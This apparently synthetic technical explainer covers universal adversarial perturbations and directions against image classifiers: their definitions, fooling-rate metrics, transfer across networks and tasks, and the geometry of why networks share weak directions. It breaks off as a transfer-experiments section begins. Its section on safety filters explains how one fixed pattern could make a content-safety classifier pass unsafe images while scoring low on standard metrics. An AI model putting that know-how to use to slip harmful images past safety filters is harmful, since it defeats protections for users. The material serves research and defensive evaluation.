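# Universal adversarial directions across image classifiers, and whether to release them

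## Universal perturbations and directions, and how their reach is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to a picture, such as "horse" or "traffic light", or "explicit" or "safe" in a content-safety classifier. Most classifiers today are neural networks trained on large numbers of example pictures. Researchers have known since 2013 that a small, carefully chosen change to a picture, often too faint for a person to notice, can make such a network return a wrong label. This change is called an adversarial perturbation. An attacker usually computes it for one picture, and it has little effect on others. A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is a single fixed pattern that works on most pictures, so once someone has computed it, anyone with a copy can add it to their own pictures.

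How useful a copy of the pattern is depends on how widely it works on networks and images other than those used to produce it. Researchers have used "universal" for several kinds of reach, and have measured them in ways that aren't always comparable.

### Pictures, classifiers and budgets

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255 at every pixel, or 150,528 numbers in all. The picture is a point x in a space with that many dimensions, and the classifier is a function k that assigns a label k(x) to every point. The surfaces between regions with different labels are the classifier's decision boundaries. A perturbation is a list of the same length as the picture's. Adding it to the picture moves the point, and the label changes if the point crosses a boundary.

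The perturbation budget is the largest shift allowed, and the literature mostly measures it in two ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the list. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the idea, set a budget of 10 in the ℓ∞ norm and 2,000 in the ℓ2 norm. The average picture in its test set had norms of about 250 and 50,000, so either budget is about 4% of the picture's own norm. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224 picture, an ℓ2 length of 2,000 changes each number by about 5 steps.

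### A pattern or a direction

Their definition has two conditions. Let μ stand for a population of pictures. A vector v is a universal perturbation for the classifier k if

1. ‖v‖ ≤ ξ, and
2. the probability that k(x + v) ≠ k(x), for a picture x drawn from μ, is at least 1 − δ.

Here ξ is the budget and δ is the share of pictures on which the pattern may fail. With ξ = 10 and δ = 0.2, no pixel value changes by more than 10 steps and at least four pictures in five change label. The ℓ∞ patterns in the 2016 paper changed between 78% and 94% of labels, depending on the network. A label counts as changed if it differs from the one the classifier gave the unaltered picture, whether or not that one was correct. A pattern that is universal for one population μ, such as holiday photographs, may not be universal for another, such as X-rays. The value of δ is a convention, and Park, Wei and colleagues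 (2021) remark in a footnote to *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* that no natural cutoff separates universal patterns from the rest.

In a per-image attack, the attacker takes one picture x and looks for the shortest r such that k(x + r) ≠ k(x). The attacker has to repeat this search for each new picture, which normally requires the network's gradients, the slopes that measure how its output responds to each input number. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used this per-image step to build a universal pattern. Their procedure starts from an empty pattern and runs through a set of pictures. When the current pattern fails to change a picture's label, the procedure computes the smallest extra push that carries the picture over a boundary, adds it to the pattern and brings the total back within the budget. It stops once enough labels change. After the pattern is built, attacking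 a new picture takes one addition and no knowledge of the network.

A network can have more than one universal perturbation, so it is safer to speak of "a" universal perturbation than "the" universal perturbation. Shuffling the order of the pictures produced five different patterns for the same network, and no two had a normalised inner product above 0.1 (1 would mean the same direction, 0 a right angle).

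In *Universal Adversarial Directions*, Choi and Farnia (2022) loosened the requirement. They fix only a vector u of length one, the universal adversarial direction (UAD), and give each picture its own multiple of it. The altered picture is x + τu, where τ may take any value between −ε and ε, and ε is the budget. Pictures can therefore be pushed by different amounts or in opposite directions, and some may not be pushed at all. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already described part of this idea in a footnote of their 2016 paper. When retraining a network on altered pictures, they kept the direction fixed and gave each picture the smallest multiple that changed its label.

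Calling a direction universal is a weaker claim than calling a fixed pattern universal, because the multiple of the direction can be chosen separately for each picture. If a pattern v works, its direction can do at least as well, since τ = ‖v‖ is one of the permitted choices. The converse does not hold, as a simple example shows. Suppose a classifier has two labels and a flat boundary, with half the pictures just to the left of it and half just to the right. A fixed pattern moves every picture the same way, so it can carry at most half of them across, but all of them can cross along the same line if the sign of the multiple is chosen for each picture.

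A direction is also harder to exploit than a UAP, because somebody has to pick τ for each picture. Choi and Farnia pick the value that most increases the network's loss, its numerical error against the true label, which requires the true label and access to the network or at least some of its answers. They also tested a variant with the same τ for every picture, which turns the direction back into an ordinary UAP. For a ResNet-18 network on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, the constant version changed 93.6% of labels and the free version changed 96.7%. For an EfficientNet-V2-S on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, they changed 62.2% and 69.4%. Varying τ added only a few points in these cases, so a fixed pattern produced most of the effect. This may not hold elsewhere, so a test of a direction should report both numbers.

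Fixed patterns and directions also differ in how easily a defender can undo them. If the pattern v is known, a classifier that first subtracts v from its input gives every altered picture the same label as the original, but this creates a new problem because clean pictures are then shifted by −v. Subtraction works less well against a direction, since the size and sign of the push vary from picture to picture. Choi and Farnia use this observation as the starting point for a proof that a contest over fixed patterns has no stable non-trivial solution, while an approximate version of the contest over directions can have one.

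### Four kinds of universality

The definition requires only universality across images, meaning that a pattern computed from one set of pictures also works on pictures outside it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 training pictures and tested on 50,000 others. Any other kind of universality is a separate claim that needs its own test.

A pattern is universal across networks if it also works on a different network with the same job. The 2016 paper uses "doubly universal" for patterns that carry over to both new pictures and new networks. A pattern is universal across datasets if it works on another sort of picture, as when one computed on everyday photographs also disrupts the classification of traffic signs or food. It is universal across tasks if it works on a network with a different job, as when a pattern from a network that names objects also works on one that locates faces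 or flags explicit images. Success on a model other than the one that produced the pattern is called transfer, or cross-task transfer if that model has a different job.

The literature uses terms for transfer inconsistently, so two papers can both report transfer across data without sharing any experiments. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) separates cross-data, cross-model, cross-domain and cross-task transfer, but its "cross-data" covers only new pictures from the same dataset, and other datasets fall under "cross-domain". *Fast Feature Fool* (Mopuri, Garg and Babu, 2017) computes a pattern on a network trained on ImageNet objects, tests it on the same architecture trained on Places, a collection of scenes, and calls this "transferability across data". That test changes both the pictures and the network's weights.

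When a perturbation is said to generalise across tasks, the usual confusion is between the pattern and the method used to compute it. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, applied one method to object recognition, segmentation (labelling every pixel) and estimating depth from a single picture. They computed a separate pattern for each network, so only the method generalised across tasks. *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack* (2020) tests the pattern itself. It computes one on VGG16, a network that names the objects in a picture, and adds it to 64 pictures for YOLOv3, which also draws boxes around objects, and for DSFD, which finds faces. YOLOv3 made errors on 35 of the 64. With so few pictures, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere between about 42% and 67%. Naming objects is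 also closely related to locating them, so the YOLOv3 result is limited evidence of transfer across tasks.

Huang and colleagues claim all four kinds at once for patterns computed on CLIP encoders, networks that place pictures and captions in a shared numerical space. They tested the patterns on zero-shot classification, retrieval, and larger systems that write captions and answer questions about pictures. They excluded every encoder under attack from the pool used to compute the pattern. But the captioning systems are built on image encoders of the CLIP type. When many systems share a backbone, a pretrained network underneath their task-specific parts, their tasks can differ much more than their networks do, so success across tasks is partly success across similar networks.

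### What the attacker has access to

An attack is white-box if the attacker knows the target network's architecture and weights, and black-box if not. A black-box attacker has two main options. One is to send images to the system and observe its outputs, which *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022) calls "black-box with probing". The other is to compute the perturbation on a surrogate model that the attacker controls and hope it transfers to the target. Attackers can also combine the two. *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (Hayes and Danezis, 2017) describes earlier work in which attackers trained a local surrogate to replicate the target's decision boundaries, then attacked the surrogate. The 2025 attack taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, lists white-box evasion, black-box evasion and transferability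 separately.

Researchers define black-box tests differently. Huang and colleagues count a test as black-box if the network under attack is not among the surrogates. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu also require that the attacker lack a large set of the target's training data. By that standard, they describe the cross-network tests of 2016 as only "semi white-box", because the patterns, though made without the target networks' weights, came from the same data on which those networks had trained.

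Access to the target can matter twice for a direction, in finding it and in choosing τ. A fixed pattern from a surrogate is a pure transfer attack, but a direction from a surrogate still needs a τ, and if the experimenter tunes τ on the target, part of the result is no longer transfer. Choi and Farnia report a "transferred fooling rate" built from four counts, like those in a diagnostic test. The rate simplifies to the share of labels that change on the target. The formula doesn't show which network was used to choose τ, so it is hard to know how much of the reported transfer would hold in a strict black-box setting.

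### What the rates count

The fooling rate is the share of pictures whose predicted label changes when the experimenter adds the perturbation. The accuracy drop is the resulting fall in the share of correct labels. The two measures can differ widely on the same data. Choi and Farnia had a VGG-19 network that labelled only 29.5% of its test pictures correctly on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 categories. Their direction lowered that share to 0.4%, an accuracy drop of 29.1 points. The fooling rate was much higher, at 99.4%, because the network had already been wrong about most pictures and those wrong labels changed too.

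Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu generalised the fooling rate to tasks without a single label per image. For a score M that compares two outputs and has a maximum of R, their generalised rate is (R − M(new output, old output)) / R, which reduces to the usual fooling rate for ordinary labels. Like the original, it measures how much the output changes, regardless of whether the output is correct. For example, random noise on one of their segmentation networks produced a generalised fooling rate of 14%, yet the network's score against the true segmentation fell only from 46.2 to 45.7.

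"Attack success rate" has at least two definitions, and a high value under one does not imply a high or low value under the other. Huang and colleagues define it as the relative loss of performance, (clean score − perturbed score) / clean score, so a classifier that falls from 80% to 40% gives a success rate of 50%. One older pattern in their comparison had a success rate of −0.9% on a captioning test because the captions scored slightly better with the pattern than without it. Park and colleagues define it as the probability that an altered picture receives a label the attacker chose in advance.

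Any of these rates should be reported with its perturbation budget. Choi and Farnia measured one method on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 at four budgets. The fooling rate was 88% when the budget was 0.1 times the average image's ℓ2 norm. It fell to 51% at 0.05 times the norm, 6.5% at 0.02, and 2% at 0.01.

A fooling rate also needs to be compared with the rate for random noise. Random changes within the same size limit fooled networks on about 10% of pictures in the 2016 experiments and on 8% to 13% in those of Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu, across six networks. The rate for noise can be higher. In *Vulnerability of deep neural networks for detecting COVID-19 cases*, random patterns changed up to 22.1% of the labels that networks gave to chest X-rays, against 85.7% to 87.4% for computed patterns of the same size. A transferred pattern with a fooling rate of 20% might therefore be a modest success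 or no better than noise, depending on the rate for noise in that setting.

### Why the rates mislead on safety filters

Everything so far suits a classifier with hundreds of labels, where nearly any change of label is an error and one error is roughly as bad as another. A content-safety classifier often has only two labels, and its two kinds of error have very different consequences. Suppose a filter receives 900 safe and 100 unsafe pictures and labels them all correctly. Adding one pattern to the pictures makes the filter label them all unsafe, while adding another makes it label them all safe.

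| | Pattern that turns everything "unsafe" | Pattern that turns everything "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling rate | 90% | 10% |
| Accuracy afterwards | 10% | 90% |
| Success rate as relative loss of accuracy | 90% | 10% |
| Safe pictures blocked | 900 of 900 | 0 of 900 |
| Unsafe pictures let through | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

On the usual measures, the pattern on the left looks nine times as strong as the one on the right. It would be a serious nuisance to anyone running the service, but it lets nothing harmful through. The pattern on the right defeats the filter completely, yet its fooling rate is the same as that of random noise on an ordinary object classifier. These measures also depend on the mix of pictures. On a test set of 500 safe and 500 unsafe pictures, both patterns would have a fooling rate of 50%.

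The example is extreme but probably not far-fetched. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that universal perturbations push most pictures towards a few dominant labels, and Park and colleagues describe the usual outcome as a single common target. With only two labels, the result depends almost entirely on which one dominates. A procedure that maximises the number of changed labels on a mostly safe test set will favour "unsafe". Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu found a milder version of this problem in segmentation, where 65.4% of the pixels in their training pictures were background. Patterns computed on those pictures had less effect on the other 20 categories, and a smaller training set with less background made the pattern more effective on three of four networks.

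Other common scores don't necessarily help. Accuracy averaged over the two classes is 50% for both patterns. The F1 score, common in tests of safety filters, combines the share of flagged pictures that are really unsafe with the share of unsafe pictures that the filter flags. It would be 0.18 for the left pattern and 0 for the right one, so both look disastrous and the score doesn't show that they differ in kind. A targeted success rate can be high even for a pattern that has no effect. If the chosen label is "safe", 90% of the pictures have it before anyone adds anything, so a blank pattern scores 90%. Park and colleagues avoid this in their transfer tests by leaving out pictures that already belong to the target class.

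Two error rates separate the cases. The false-positive rate is the share of safe pictures that the filter blocks, and the false-negative rate is the share of unsafe pictures that it passes. *UnsafeBench* (2024), a benchmark of image safety classifiers, reports both. In one comparison with no attack, GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, had a false-positive rate of 0.425 and a false-negative rate of 0.144, while another classifier had 0.166 and 0.306. If a filter already passes 30 of every 100 unsafe pictures, a pattern can change the result only for the other 70, so the relevant figure is the share of previously flagged unsafe pictures that pass once the pattern is added.

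Results for a direction also have to include the sign. Suppose that adding u makes the filter label every picture "safe" and subtracting it makes the filter label every picture "unsafe". If τ can be chosen separately for each picture, the fooling rate on the 1,000 pictures is 100%, but 90 of those percentage points are false alarms. Someone trying to get harmful pictures past the filter would use only the positive sign and would not need to choose τ for each picture.

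## Theory: why classifiers might share a weak direction

The simplest classifiers that can share a direction are linear. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight, sums the products and adds a constant b. If w is the list of weights, scaled to length one, a picture x has the score w·x + b. Suppose a positive score means "unsafe" and a negative score means "safe". The picture's margin is its distance from the boundary between the two, which equals the absolute value of its score. Adding a vector v to the picture changes the score by w·v.

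Take two such classifiers, A and B, whose weight vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.2. A step of length 1 along A's weight vector raises A's score by 1 and B's by 0.2. It can flip pictures with margins up to 1 on A, but only those with margins up to 0.2 on B. Flipping a picture with a margin of 1 on B requires a step of length 5 in the same direction.

Whether an attacker can take the longer step depends on how the allowed perturbation length compares with pictures' distances from the decision boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated in 2016 that random noise needs an ℓ2 length of about 20,000 to change the label of a typical ImageNet picture. This is roughly √d times the picture's distance from the boundary, where d is the number of pixel values. For a 224-by-224 colour picture √d is 388, so the distance is about 50. Their universal patterns had a length of 2,000, or 40 times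 that distance. If the boundary were flat, such a pattern would carry a typical picture across whenever its cosine with the shortest route to the boundary exceeded about 0.025, so a cosine of 0.2 would be more than enough.

Even a cosine of 0.025 is far more than chance would produce. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is about 0.003 here. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) also show in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that the probability of a cosine of size t or more is at most 2·exp(−(d − 1)t²/2). This bound is about one in 900 for t = 0.01 and less than 10⁻¹³⁰⁰ for t = 0.2.

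Choi and Farnia computed a universal direction separately for each of six ImageNet networks. The cosines between these directions ranged from 0.13 to 0.35 in absolute value, with an average of 0.24, while those between ordinary universal perturbations for the same networks were at most 0.01. The signs of the cosines mean little, because a vector and its negative represent the same universal direction. On CIFAR-10, the reported signs aren't even consistent with one vector per network. Three of the cosines are −0.70, 0.54 and 0.73, which correspond to angles of 134, 57 and 43 degrees. No three vectors can form those angles, because the largest exceeds the sum of the other two. Presumably a vector's sign changed between runs.

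The overlap expected by chance also depends on how many dimensions the directions can occupy. Two random directions in the same 100-dimensional subspace have a typical cosine of 0.1, and in 16 dimensions it is 0.25. If different networks' weak directions all fell in one small subspace, they would therefore overlap noticeably even if the networks had nothing else in common.

### Fixed vectors and free signs

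In a two-label linear classifier with score w·x + b, adding a fixed vector v to every picture changes every score by the same amount, w·v, which has the same effect as changing the constant b. If w·v is positive, some pictures change from "safe" to "unsafe" and none change the other way. If it is negative, the reverse happens. The ranking of the pictures by score stays the same. If every incoming picture contained v, the operator could cancel its effect by moving the threshold.

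A direction is worse for the operator than a fixed vector because the attacker can choose its sign. Adding w to safe pictures and subtracting it from unsafe ones produces both kinds of error at once. It also mixes up the order of the scores, so no single threshold will separate the two groups again. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) gives this difference as the reason for studying directions rather than vectors when the boundary is flat.

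### Boundaries that face the same way

Deep networks have curved, complicated decision boundaries, but near any one picture the boundary may look roughly flat. The shortest perturbation that takes a picture x to the boundary, r(x), meets the boundary at a right angle, so its direction shows which way the boundary faces near x. In a two-label linear classifier, every r(x) lies along the same line.

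Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured how close a real network, CaffeNet, comes to this. They computed r(x) for a set of validation pictures, scaled each vector to length one, and made them the columns of a matrix. They then took the matrix's singular value decomposition. The top singular vector is the direction with which the columns align best, measured by the sum of squared cosines, and each later one is the best direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Each vector's singular value measures how well the columns align with it. These values decline slowly for random columns but declined quickly for CaffeNet, so a fairly small number of singular vectors accounted for most of the directions the boundary faced.

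If that subspace matters, a random vector inside it should fool the network more often than ordinary noise. The researchers drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the space spanned by the top 100 singular vectors and tested it on pictures they hadn't used in the decomposition. It fooled the network on nearly 38% of them, compared with 10% for noise of the same length and 85% for a universal perturbation. They attribute the gap between the random vector and the universal perturbation to their algorithm's choice of a specific direction within the subspace.

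The 2017 analysis turned the observation into a theorem. Suppose the boundary is locally flat, every picture is at distance 1 from it, and all the routes r(x) lie in an m-dimensional subspace. Then there is a vector of length at most √(e·m)/δ, with e ≈ 2.718, such that either adding or subtracting it changes the label of all but a share δ of the pictures. The proof picks the vector at random from the subspace. A linear classifier with L labels has m = L − 1, because its boundaries are perpendicular to differences between L weight vectors.

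With 1,000 labels and δ = 0.2, the guaranteed length is about 260 times the distance to the boundary. The patterns of 2016 needed only 40 times that distance, and random noise needs about 390 times. The bound is loose (with two labels it gives 8.2, when a step of 1 is enough), but the more basic problem, according to Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, is that m is typically larger than the number of labels in deep networks, which makes the guaranteed length larger still. They conclude that the flat model explains the vulnerability only in part.

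### Boundaries that bend the same way

Their other explanation is curvature. Imagine a picture inside a circle of radius 50, 1 unit from the edge. The attacker moves it parallel to the nearest stretch of edge. If the edge were a straight line, the picture would never cross it. With a circle, it crosses after √(50² − 49²), or about 10 units. The same is true in the opposite direction, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a sign. The 2017 paper calls a boundary that wraps around the picture like this positively curved.

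The theorem for this case requires a subspace of m dimensions in which the boundary is positively curved, near almost every picture, along most directions. If the curvature is at least κ (one over the radius), there is a fixed vector of length

√(2·ln(2/δ)/m)/κ + 1/√κ

that changes nearly all labels. It fails on at most a share δ of the pictures, plus the share of directions in the subspace that lack the curvature. With a radius of 50, m = 100 and δ = 0.2, the length comes to about 18 times the distance to the boundary. I chose those values for illustration, but they show how curvature could make a fixed pattern much cheaper than the flat model allows.

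Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that deep networks have such shared curved directions, and that random vectors drawn from the curved subspace work well as universal perturbations. This conflicts with earlier accounts that attributed adversarial vulnerability to networks being too linear or their boundaries too flat. It also means that a pattern with a low cosine with r(x) isn't necessarily harmless, since the sideways step in the example has a cosine of zero.

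### The top singular vector as a universal direction

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020), in *Universalization of Any Adversarial Attack using Very Few Test Examples*, go from the subspace to a single direction. They run a per-image attack on a sample of pictures, scale each resulting perturbation to length one, and take the top singular vector v of the collection. Let λ be the average squared cosine between v and the per-image directions, and let ε be the length of the longest per-image perturbation. They assume that any push that reaches far enough along a picture's own attack direction will change its label. Then, for any δ between 0 and √λ, a push of length ε/δ along v has a fooling rate of at least

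(per-image fooling rate) − (1 − λ)/(1 − δ²).

If λ = 0.9 and δ = 0.5, the universal push is twice as long as the longest per-image push and loses at most 13 percentage points. If the typical cosine is 0.2, λ is 0.04 and the bound on the loss is at least 96 points, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing. It explains universal directions only where one direction dominates, although Kamath and colleagues say the proof extends to a few leading directions.

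Their experiments did better than the bound suggests. On a ResNet-18, the singular values dropped similarly for three per-image attacks, whether computed from 500 images or 10,000. On ImageNet networks, a direction computed from 64 images worked as well as one computed from 1,024. They also prove that if the top singular value is well separated from the next, the number of images needed grows only logarithmically with the number of pixel values.

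Kamath and colleagues write the universal push as ±(ε/δ)v, and their proof allows a different sign for each picture. Strictly, then, their result is about directions, and a fixed pattern, added with the same sign to every picture, could fool the classifier less often.

Choi and Farnia reach a similar construction by approximating the network's loss as linear around each picture. Under this approximation, the best fixed pattern points along the average of the loss gradients, while the best direction is their top principal component, the singular vector that captures the most squared length. These can differ in the two-label linear classifier, where the gradients point along w for one class and along −w for the other. In a balanced set the gradients largely cancel when averaged, but squaring removes the sign, so the principal component still recovers w. The construction doesn't depend on images,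 and *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) applies it to neural networks that recover messages from noisy communication channels.

The claim that adversarial perturbations are "low-rank" doesn't establish that this shared subspace exists. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a locally linear network with C labels, the shortest perturbation of a picture lies in a space of at most C dimensions. That space can differ for each picture, so with ten labels, the spaces for a thousand pictures could together span up to 10,000 dimensions. The paper's measurements also decompose the perturbations image by image, so they don't test for a direction common to many images. The paper also reports that a subspace built from one model speeds up attacks on another with a different architecture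 and training data. This is indirect evidence that models share something, though it doesn't identify a single shared direction.

### A classifier that can undo the pattern

The geometry so far explains why one network might be weak in the same direction at many pictures, but not why two networks would share that direction. Choi and Farnia approach this question through a game. The attacker first chooses a pattern v within the budget. A defender then looks within a family F, such as all the networks with a given architecture, and chooses the classifier with the lowest average loss on the altered pictures. A pattern with a high value in this game would hurt even the member of F best suited to resist it.

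Their first theorem shows that no fixed pattern v has any advantage in this game, provided that for every classifier f(x) in F and every vector b, the classifier f(x + b) is also in F. Choosing the best f for pictures shifted by v is then the same as choosing the best f and b together for pictures shifted by v + b. Since b can be any vector, v + b can be too, so every pattern has the same value as a blank one.

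The game therefore has no pure Nash equilibrium with a non-zero pattern. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy, and "pure" here means that the attacker settles on one pattern instead of choosing at random among several. The classifier can respond to any such pattern by subtracting it.

Choi and Farnia consider the condition on F mild and say that it applies to multi-layer networks. It holds if the first layer connects every pixel to every unit, because the layer's constants can absorb the shift. A standard convolutional network has at most one constant per filter, shared across all positions in the image, and this can't absorb an arbitrary pattern. Such a network meets the condition only with an added subtraction step in front of it.

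A larger limitation is that the classifier in the game can depend on v. A network trained without knowledge of v was not trained to subtract it. The theorem shows that a family of classifiers that can adapt to a fixed pattern can neutralize it, but it does not show how well the pattern transfers between existing networks. Fixed patterns do transfer between them to some degree.

For directions, the attacker chooses u and then a separate multiple for each picture. Choi and Farnia couldn't solve this game exactly, so they replaced the loss on altered pictures with an approximation,

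L(f) + η · average of (u·gᵢ)²,

where L(f) is the classifier's loss on clean pictures, gᵢ is the gradient of the loss at picture i, and η is a positive constant. Their second theorem gives two conditions under which this approximate game has an equilibrium with one fixed direction:

- A set of matrices, each built from one classifier's clean loss and gradients, is convex and compact. Convexity means that a weighted average of the matrices for two classifiers is always the matrix of some other classifier in F.
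- For every classifier that minimises the clean loss plus η times the squared top singular value of its gradients, the top singular vector is unique.

If several directions tie for the top singular value, the attacker may have to choose at random within the small subspace they span. The proof allows the attacker to mix directions, gets an equilibrium from a standard minimax theorem, and then uses uniqueness to show that the mixture contains only one direction.

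Convexity is the harder condition to believe. Nothing about how deep networks are built ensures that averaging two networks' gradient matrices gives the matrix of a third, and Choi and Farnia assume it without testing it. They did check uniqueness and found a distinct top singular value in every network they examined. But exact ties are unlikely in real data, and the theorem requires uniqueness at the classifiers that minimise the combined objective, which ordinary training doesn't produce. The approximation is most reliable for small pushes, but their main experiments allowed pushes of a tenth of the average picture's length.

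Even where the conditions hold, the equilibrium does not guarantee that every classifier is vulnerable to the direction. It bounds a quantity that includes the clean loss, so a classifier could resist the direction completely and still satisfy the bound by being less accurate on ordinary pictures. The result suggests why directions could transfer better than fixed patterns, but experiments are needed to show whether they do.

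Researchers have also used the idea of an adaptive opponent when computing fixed patterns. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* that a single frozen network is a poor training target, so they optimise the pattern against changing pairs of models and data.

### Shared features

Two networks might instead share a weakness because of their training data. Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that networks rely on "non-robust features", properties of a picture that help to predict its label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Networks trained on similar data tend to learn many of the same features, so a perturbation that misleads one network by reversing such a feature may mislead others too.

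Park and colleagues tested how far this applies to universal perturbations. They took pictures from ten broad ImageNet classes, picked a random new class for each picture, added a perturbation that pushed the network towards that class, and relabelled the picture as that class. For example, a picture of a dog might carry a perturbation towards "bird" and the label "bird". The original content no longer predicted the label, so a new network trained on these pictures could learn only from the perturbations. They tested the new network on unaltered pictures with their correct labels, where guessing gives 10% accuracy.

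The new network reached 74.5% accuracy with per-image perturbations and 23.2% with universal ones. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 64.3% and 23.3%. So universal perturbations contain some information about the classes, but much less than per-image ones.

Accuracy falls quickly as each perturbation has to work on more pictures. In a separate series, it fell to 57.1% for two pictures, 34.3% for 16 and 19.1% for 256. Park and colleagues think that optimising over several pictures changes the kind of perturbation that results, rather than just splitting a limited budget between the pictures, because halving the budget of the per-image perturbations still left accuracy at 76.6%.

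Oddly, universal perturbations look more meaningful to people than per-image ones do. When magnified, those aimed at "bird" contain recognisable bird heads, and the patches that look most like the target class also fool the network most often. Universal perturbations still work to some extent after a sideways shift, while per-image ones do no better than chance after a shift of more than eight pixels. How much a perturbation looks like a bird to people is evidently different from how much it helps a network learn about birds.

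In Park and colleagues' tests, universal perturbations transferred less well between networks than per-image ones, as they should if networks share a weakness because they share non-robust features. This suggests that a pattern can work on thousands of pictures without exploiting something fundamental that all networks share. The researchers tested only perturbations aimed at a chosen class and computed by one standard method, but they expect untargeted ones to behave similarly because these usually push most pictures towards a common label.

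Whether a network shares a direction with others also depends on how it was trained. Park and colleagues enlarged a universal perturbation from an ordinary network and applied it to one trained to resist adversarial perturbations. It had no effect on the resistant network at any scale they tried. A direction can therefore be common among ordinarily trained networks but absent from others that do the same task.

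### Early layers, pixels and representations

Classifiers could also share features in their early layers, which respond to simple properties such as edges and colours before later layers combine them into objects. If separately trained networks have similar early layers, one pattern could disturb all of them. This would matter particularly for transfer across tasks, since an object classifier and a content-safety classifier need different late features but may rely on similar early ones.

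There is little direct evidence for this. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2018), as described by Kamath and colleagues, looked for pixel patterns that cause the largest change in a chosen hidden layer across many pictures. They had to find the best layer by experiment, so the method's success doesn't show that early layers are responsible. The other evidence comes from Gupta and colleagues, whose main finding limits what shared features can explain.

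Gupta and colleagues distinguish data-space attacks, which change the picture itself, from representation-space attacks, which change the list of numbers that a hidden layer produces from the picture. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting point. They then computed a single perturbation, either to the pixels or at one of several hidden layers, that pushed 20 pictures from one class towards another.

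The pixel perturbations worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks other than those used to compute them. The hidden-layer perturbations worked on their source networks but mostly failed on the others. Larger budgets didn't help, and neither did computing the perturbation on up to seven networks at once. Perturbations did occasionally transfer at the first layer tested. Gupta and colleagues suggest that representations may not have diverged as much by that point. This fits the early-layer explanation, but the networks all had the same architecture and training data, which makes similar early layers especially likely.

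A simple model shows how a change to the pixels can affect two networks equally when a change to their representations does not. Let φ(x) be a network's representation of a picture and let its output be w·φ(x). A second network uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is an invertible matrix, and the weights Qᵀw. The matrices cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, and any change to the pixels affects both outputs equally. Adding the same change δ to each representation moves the first network's output by w·δ and the second's by w·(Qδ). These are equal for every δ only if Qᵀw = w, which is the sense in which the representations have to align.

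If Q is a random rotation of an H-dimensional representation, the best attack on the first network is as likely to help the second as to harm it. The ratio of its effect on the second network to its effect on the first has a standard deviation of 1/√H, or about 0.045 for H = 500. The same calculation gave 0.003 for random directions in pixel space.

The model clearly separates the two kinds of attack, but its account of pixel attacks assumes most of what needs explaining. It treats the networks as computing the same function on every possible input, which guarantees that they make the same mistakes. Real networks agree on most ordinary pictures, but they may not agree once someone has added an adversarial pattern. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a rotation.

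A universal perturbation is added to the pixels, which makes it a data-space attack, so the 2025 result doesn't predict that it will fail to transfer. The result does weaken one argument for expecting transfer, because two networks can extract the same information but store it in different directions. The argument from identical functions doesn't apply to networks with different tasks either, since an object classifier and a safety filter are meant to give different outputs. A shared backbone would restore the alignment between their representations. In language models, for example, Gupta and colleagues found average cosines above 0.9 between the representations of variants fine-tuned from one model, and below 0.05 between independently developed models.

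### Many weak directions

All of these accounts allow a network to have more than one universal perturbation, and the subspace theorems predict many, because they apply to vectors drawn at random from the subspace. The five dissimilar patterns that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed for one network are consistent with that prediction. The inner product of any two patterns was at most 0.1. That limit is nearly 40 times the typical value for unrelated vectors in the full pixel space, but unrelated vectors in a subspace of a few hundred dimensions would have inner products of similar size.

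Researchers disagree about what the low inner products mean. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took them as a sign of diversity. Based on their results with shifted perturbations, Park and colleagues doubt that the inner product of two pixel patterns is the right measure. If a pattern of bird heads is moved a few pixels to the left, its inner product with the original may drop close to zero, even though it contains the same bird heads and still fools the network. When they computed several perturbations for one target class from different starting points, the results looked alike. Adding a training term that encouraged differences in the network's hidden layers mostly rearranged the same motifs. They got more variety by training a network on finer labels and targeting individual kinds of bird.

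Choi and Farnia's fixed patterns had cosines of almost exactly zero between networks, yet they still transferred to some extent. Comparing one pattern from each network can therefore miss a weakness they share, and a low cosine between two patterns is no evidence that either would fail on the other's network. A defender who recognises or subtracts one known pattern still leaves the network's other universal perturbations in place.

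## Experiments across networks trained for the same task

The theory allows one pattern to work on several networks, but it doesn't predict how often this happens. Researchers measure it by testing a pattern from one network on others that sort pictures into the same categories.

### Six ImageNet networks

In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested whether universal adversarial patterns transfer between six networks trained on ImageNet. They built one pattern for each network from small changes computed on 10,000 training images, about ten per category, and let the pattern change each pixel value by at most 10 steps. They then tested every pattern on all six networks, using 50,000 validation images.

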